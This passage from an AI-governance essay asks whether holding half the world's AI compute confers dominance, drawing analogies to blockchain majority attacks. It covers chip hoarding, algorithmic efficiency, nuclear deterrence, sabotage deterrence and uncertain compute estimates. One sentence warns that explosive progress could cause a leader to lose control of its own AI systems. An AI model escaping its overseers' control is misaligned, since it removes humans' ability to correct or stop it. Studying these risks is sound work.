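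This growth leads to more growth, as Eyal and Sirer expected of a selfish pool. But a selfish pool gains by wasting other miners' work, whereas when Anthropic reinvests its revenue, its rivals' chips and models work as well as before. Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who find the service worth paying for, and Patel thinks most of the value goes to them.

Rivals can still suffer, because chip production can't expand quickly. By May 2026, the rental price of AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. A smaller developer with a fixed budget could then rent about 23% fewer chips. The equivalent in mining is buying more machines, which raises the difficulty for everyone else. Miners consider this ordinary competition, not an attack.

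There is no fixed share of AI compute above which reinvestment sustains a developer's growth. The return depends on what a developer earns from each chip, so one with 5% of the world's compute and the best model could outgrow one with 25% and a mediocre model. The selfish-mining thresholds of one third and one quarter therefore can't be used to predict when a developer's growth will become self-sustaining.

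Hoarding chips is closer to selfish mining, because rivals can't use chips that someone else holds. Patel says that Meta and SpaceX are hoarding compute by paying for data centres before they have a customer, then deciding whether to use the chips themselves or rent them out for at least twice the usual price. He also said that anyone with $400 million who could persuade ASML, a chip-equipment manufacturer, to sell them one of its most advanced machines should buy it, wait, and resell it for over $1 billion. Supply is concentrated enough to make hoarding a real possibility. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

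Like hiding a block, holding chips back costs money at first, because an idle chip earns nothing and loses value as newer ones appear. A selfish pool recovers its losses because the protocol makes the puzzle easier, while an owner of idle chips recovers them only if the shortage lasts. It might last, since Patel expects the supply chain to take years to respond to high prices. But the companies he describes as hoarders don't leave their chips idle for long, and SpaceX has profited from the shortage by renting chips to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

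Contracts signed in advance are a more effective way to shut out competitors. A developer that reserves a large part of next year's production leaves fewer chips for everyone else and sacrifices nothing, because it can use the chips itself. Patel's estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will take 40–50% of the compute added in 2027 is based partly on contracts they have already signed. Still, rivals lose only the chance to buy more chips, and none of their past work is wasted.

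Secrecy is another possible counterpart. A selfish pool builds on its hidden blocks while everyone else extends an older block. An AI developer could similarly keep its best model to itself and use it to build the next, while its rivals worked with weaker models. Patel thinks a six-month gap between a developer's internal and public models would matter more as progress sped up. Forethought expects leaders could demand exclusive access to the best systems and justify this on grounds of security or productivity.

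When the developer released the hidden model, a rival's newly trained model might become hard to sell. This is the closest AI equivalent of an orphan block, but the rival would keep its model and what it learned from training it, while the miner of an orphan block gets no reward for it.

Hiding a model also costs money at first, because a model that outsiders can't use brings in no revenue. Patel argues that OpenAI and Anthropic already earn less per megawatt because they hold back their best models, which limits how much they can bid for new compute. Secrecy would therefore be worthwhile only if the hidden model sped up research more than the lost revenue could have.

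## Where the comparison with AI compute fails

The comparison between AI chips and uranium is better known. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) works through it carefully, and its method is a good model for testing the comparison with hashrate.

They first matched the two processes step by step. Miners dig up uranium ore and process it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and an enrichment plant turns this into reactor fuel or weapons material. Chipmakers turn raw materials into AI chips, and developers use the chips to train a model. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both produce something with peaceful and harmful uses.

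Chips differ from uranium in several ways. Inspectors can detect uranium at a border by its radiation, but they can't detect chips this way. Chips also do the computing themselves, which makes them more like centrifuges than uranium. The most serious difference is that anyone with moderate skill who obtains a copy of a trained model can use it without repeating the training, whereas knowing how to design a nuclear weapon is often not enough to build one.

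These differences matter only where a conclusion depends on them. In the comparison with nuclear controls, for example, radiation detectors would not find smuggled chips, but inspectors could still keep records of who makes chips and where they go. This might even be easier than for nuclear equipment, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each dual-use item under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The conclusion drawn from hashrate is that danger begins at one half of the world's AI compute, so each difference between hashrate and compute might raise that threshold, lower it or remove it.

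Uranium enrichment is another case where share can be the wrong thing to measure. Nuclear inspectors watch a state's enrichment capacity because it determines breakout time, the shortest time in which the state could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. That time depends on the state's own capacity, not its share of the world's. Some dangers from AI also depend on an absolute amount. If a certain amount of compute is enough to train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the danger doesn't shrink when other people buy more chips. Holding half of all compute could only be a danger threshold for harms that depend on being stronger than others.

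### No rule gives the majority victory

A miner with 51% of the hashrate has 4% more than all other miners combined. The most-work rule gives that miner control over recent blocks, because nodes discard the branch with less work, however small the difference. A company with 51% of the world's AI compute would also have 4% more than its rivals combined, but nobody would discard what the rivals had made. Courts would still enforce the rivals' contracts, customers could still prefer their products, and a slight lead in chips would not make an opposing army surrender.

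The United States already has a compute majority of a kind, with about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity to China's 15%, according to estimates cited in *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A miner with 75% of a blockchain's hashrate could orphan every block that a 15% miner found, but the United States cannot use its compute to cancel Chinese developers' work. Although its export controls have made chips scarcer and more expensive for them, in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek still matched OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model, at about a tenth of the training cost.

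The example is not conclusive, because competing companies control most of the American chips, nobody has tried to use them all together against China, and the AI systems that people fear most don't exist yet. But a majority of compute clearly does not cancel a minority's work by itself, so one half is not a sharp threshold unless AI can make its owner powerful enough to cancel that work without a rule.

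### Would an AI lead give a decisive advantage?

Researchers call that much power a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to "achieve complete world domination", and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* opens with his definition. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a stricter definition, which also requires the holder to be able to keep its position indefinitely.

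*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might provide such an advantage and distinguishes two levels of it. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", the state could also prevent nuclear retaliation. AI might make this possible by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

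AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* bases a similar worry on cost. By the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading country could then build the systems needed for a disarming strike faster than its rivals could build countermeasures.

Some people also think a short lead would be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI progress became explosive, because one side might go from roughly human-level systems to far superhuman ones in that time.

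Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about the subject for Foreign Affairs, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits what even a technologically dominant state can impose on others. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, a first strike that destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would still leave enough warheads for terrible retaliation. Out of 1,000 warheads, 50 would survive. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even if an attack disables their command networks. The United States did not use its temporary nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, according to the summary.

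Patell and Guest write that it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible, because several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that if AI spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether reaching any particular level of AI would be enough to dominate rivals. If AI improves in many small steps, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one that is only slightly behind. The leader would therefore need a large gap, which rivals can close by stealing its models, training their own on its models' answers, or sabotaging its data centres. Explosive progress might open a gap faster than rivals could close it,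 but they argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, and therefore its advantage.

A country might also outgrow everyone else without using weapons, as 80,000 Hours describes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that growth might speed up for a time after human-level AI arrives, so a country with a head start would keep pulling further ahead. But it would succeed only if it tried hard, partly because it would have to stop its technology from spreading. A commenter thought this would be easier than the essay suggests, because leaks and spying happen at ordinary human speed and would not help rivals much against a country progressing a hundred times faster than normal.

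The sceptics are more convincing on the military argument for now, because a leading state would have to risk its own cities on untested technology. The economic argument is harder to settle because it depends on how much AI speeds up growth. Neither argument depends on anyone holding half of the world's compute. A state with 40% of the compute and a large lead in capability could be more dangerous than one with 60% and a narrow lead.

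### One third of the compute with twice the efficiency

Every hash has the same chance of producing a valid block, whoever computes it, and a better machine just has a higher hashrate. AI compute, by contrast, is only an input, and some developers get much more out of the same amount than others.

A developer with a third of the world's compute can match all its rivals combined if it gets twice as much from each chip as they do. Its output is 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, and theirs is 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. More generally, a developer that is k times as efficient as its rivals can match them with a 1/(1 + k) share of the compute.

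A twofold difference is plausible because algorithms improve quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, then compares capability with training compute. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. Among the models with the best algorithms at each date, it falls about ninefold a year.

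These estimates are very uncertain. The sixfold figure has a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, and the ninefold figure from threefold to fortyfold. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, Ho and colleagues had to know how much compute alone improves a model. They could measure this only in three families of Meta's Llama models, and the results differed widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

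The table shows how much compute a developer needs to match everyone else, and how many months its algorithms must be ahead of theirs.

| Output per chip, compared with rivals | Share needed to match all rivals | Algorithmic lead, at sixfold a year | Algorithmic lead, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 67% | 5 months behind | 8 months behind |
| equal | 50% | none | none |
| twice | 33% | 5 months | 8 months |
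| three times | 25% | 7 months | 12 months |
| six times | 14% | 12 months | 20 months |

Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other on their scale, while the best models improved by 0.55 points a year. The leading developers were therefore probably a few months apart. Some of that gap comes from differences in compute, so it is only a rough guide to differences in algorithms. But it suggests that leads as long as those in the table are possible, so differences in efficiency can greatly raise or lower the share of compute a developer needs to outproduce its rivals. A developer with 60% of the compute and half its rivals' efficiency would produce less than they would.

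The same estimates suggest that a developer's advantage does not jump when its share of compute passes one half. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, each doubling of training compute raises capability by the same amount, equal to about two and a half months of progress by the leading models. A developer with 51% of the world's compute would then be less than five days ahead of a single rival with 49%, if both used the same algorithms and spent the same fraction of their compute on their largest training run. Compute is also used for experiments and for running copies of a model, where the benefit may be closer to proportional, but having 4% more compute than the rival is a small advantage there too.

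However, efficiency depends on compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to measure how much compute various improvements had saved. Switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that modern systems use made training 7.9 times as efficient for a modest performance target and 29 times for a harder one. Extrapolating, they estimate a gain of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets.

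Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from the same algorithms. A small developer with a clever idea might therefore be unable to profit from it, or even to discover that it works. This objection is strong if the efficient developer is a newcomer, but much weaker between large companies. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so the increase from 77 to 352 took several thousand times as much compute. A developer with twice its rival's compute would gain only slightly more from the same algorithms. The large-scale figures are also extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in today's leading systems.

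IAPS defends compute differently, arguing that when algorithms improve, developers train larger models and serve more customers rather than buy fewer chips. This is true and explains why compute remains valuable. But efficiency still multiplies whatever compute a developer has, so its share of the chips alone doesn't determine whether it is ahead.

AI output also varies in kind, and there is no common unit like the hash for adding it up. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test, and worse on a test involving images, than their overall ability predicted, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A million copies of a weak model may fail at a problem that one copy of a stronger model solves.

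### Rivals who do not add up

Honest miners combine their computing power without having to coordinate, because they all extend the same chain. AI developers mostly work separately. Each pays for its own training runs, keeps most of the results private and often repeats work a competitor has already done.

Suppose a developer has 40% of the world's compute and the other 60% belongs to one bloc whose members share chips and results. The bloc has one and a half times as much compute as the developer and, by Ho and colleagues' estimates and the same assumptions as before, would be about six weeks ahead. If the 60% instead belonged to six rivals with 10% each who shared nothing, the developer would have four times as much compute as any of them and would be about five months ahead of each.

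An attacker with 40% of a blockchain's hashrate faces the other 60% whether one rival or many control it, so the two situations are almost the same. An AI developer with 40% of compute would be behind a single rival with 60%, but well ahead of each rival if the 60% were divided among many. A developer therefore needs a smaller share to lead when its rivals are divided. Even a developer with 20% would have twice the compute of its largest rival if eight others had 10% each. A developer's compute relative to the strongest rival or alliance is more informative than its share of the world total.

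But the rivals could merge, pool their chips or license each other's models, and a threatening leader would give them a reason to. They also help each other a little without any agreement, because models and algorithms are much easier to share than chips. Published methods and freely downloadable models are useful to all of them, though also to the leader.

Honest miners only have to run the software, but an alliance of AI developers would have to negotiate who trains the shared model, who may use it and what happens if someone leaves. Models of AI competition can easily leave this out. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, for example, describes a model of lasting income gaps that has only two blocs, with no third parties or alliances. That model can't show whether six weak rivals would unite in time.

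A developer can also be ahead of each rival without being able to defeat all of them. If the 40% developer acted aggressively towards one of the six, the other five would have more reason to combine.

### Leads that outlast the chips

A mining pool that had 60% of the hashrate last month and has 30% today is no more likely to find the next block than another pool with 30%. An AI developer that loses its majority of compute still benefits from its past compute, because it keeps its trained models and research results, and running a model takes much less compute than training it.

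How much this past work matters depends on how fast compute grows. If the amount in use triples every year, the latest year accounts for two thirds of all the AI computation ever done. A developer that had 60% of the compute in every earlier year and 30% in the latest year has done 40% of the total, which is more than its current share but no longer a majority. Old models also lose value as algorithms improve. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a rival could match a year-old model with a sixth of the compute that went into it.

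RAND has studied when an early lead in human-level AI would last, and contrasts two views. In one, AI is like earlier technologies, where rivals invest and imitate, so the lead erodes and the main uncertainty is how quickly. In the other, the leader can entrench its position and permanently limit rivals' ability to compete.

The small gaps that Ho and colleagues found between the leading developers fit the first view better, but they reflect a period when people did most AI research. If AI systems take over more of this work, a developer with better systems could improve them faster, and its lead could grow. Patell and Guest mention this possibility as one reason the United States might get powerful AI well before other countries.

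Rivals can also steal the advantage stored in a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that, with current security, AI companies could not prevent a well-resourced state from stealing their models. The thief would get the benefit of the compute that went into a model without buying it, but would still need chips to run the model and the skill to improve it.

Because past work persists, a developer that has been ahead for years needs a smaller share of compute to dominate than one that has only just acquired its chips. A newcomer with 55% of the world's compute might need months of training and research to catch up with an established rival that had 30%.

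### What defenders can do

Users of a blockchain under attack can wait for more confirmations, change the mining algorithm or abandon the coin. None of these responses has a close equivalent for AI. Waiting doesn't help if the leader's advantage is growing. No government can make a rival's chips useless by changing a rule in software, as Bitcoin Gold tried to do to its attackers' machines. And nobody can escape the effects of the leading AI developer the way users can abandon a coin.

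Defenders have other tools because AI compute is physical equipment that depends on suppliers, buildings and electricity. A government can restrict chip sales, refuse a data centre a power connection or use competition law to block a merger. IAPS compares export controls on chips with the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. These measures mostly limit future growth. An export ban would reduce the number of chips a rival gets next year, but it wouldn't remove those already installed. Laws also work much better against a domestic company than against a foreign government.

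Sabotage is a faster way to stop a bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which no state tries to dominate AI because its rivals would wreck the project with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. They think this already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. If so, a state close to dominance would be in more danger of attack than one far from it, and even a majority of compute might not be enough to take over.

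Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such deterrence could last indefinitely. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers might learn to spread training over many sites. Eventually, nobody would need a big data centre to surpass today's best systems, so there might be no obvious target to destroy.

With AI compute, the defence can also be as harmful as what it prevents. An exchange that demands 150 confirmations inconveniences its customers, but a missile strike on a data centre could start a war. Patell and Guest are concerned with this risk. Governments act on what they believe, so a state that feared for its survival might start a preventive war even if a decisive advantage was technically impossible.

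Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce the risk by making credible promises not to threaten other nations' survival. They admit that this is difficult, because the promises would have to hold when the United States was far stronger than it is today, and its leaders or their intentions might have changed by then.

Because rivals could resist, through sabotage or other means, a state would need a larger share of AI compute to dominate them. But the possibility of resistance also lowers the share at which harm could begin, since a war might start as soon as rivals became frightened enough, which could happen at a share well below one half.

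### Shares that nobody can count

On most blockchains, an observer can estimate a pool's share of the hashrate by counting its blocks, but AI chips leave no such public record. Even on Monero, which hides its miners, researchers could count Qubic's blocks once they had found the traces it left.

Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute starts from the company's statement that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch must judge whether this covers only the computing equipment or the whole data centre, how long chips take to go into service, and which of Nvidia's chips OpenAI uses. A separate method, based on the company's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, reassuringly close to the 1.74 million from the first method.

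The evidence for Anthropic is less consistent. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Epoch relies mainly on OpenAI's figure and allows for a larger error because it comes from a competitor.

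Epoch's 90% range for OpenAI's compute runs from 28% below its central estimate to 26% above it. If Epoch estimated with the same precision that a developer had half of the world's compute, the 90% range for the developer's share would be 36% to 63%, even if the world total were known exactly. The danger would still begin at the same share, but someone who wanted to be fairly sure of responding before the developer reached one half would have to act when the estimate reached about 40%.

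Better records could narrow this range. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are easier to track than data or algorithms because they are physical and come from very few suppliers. They discuss an international chip registry and compulsory reports from cloud companies, similar to the accounting that inspectors use for nuclear material. Such records would show where the chips are, but not how efficiently people use them.

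### Damage that lasts

A reorganization ends when the attacker withdraws their machines. The ledger then works again, as it did on Ethereum Classic and Bitcoin Gold, although people who lost money may never recover it.

Someone who used AI to seize political power might keep it after losing the compute majority that made the seizure possible. By then they might control the police, the courts and the supply of chips, and could use that control to rebuild their share of compute. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Patell and Guest are less certain that an advantage would last, noting that rivals might expect to catch up or to find strengths outside AI.

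Even a modest chance of permanent harm lowers the share of compute at which precautions are worthwhile. An exchange that pauses deposits weighs the disruption against a loss it can probably survive. When a loss could be permanent and affect whole countries, a much smaller probability justifies equally disruptive precautions.

This does not justify every precaution, however. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on compute can themselves concentrate power. A government that took charge of the world's AI chips to stop a company from getting half of them would itself have a majority.
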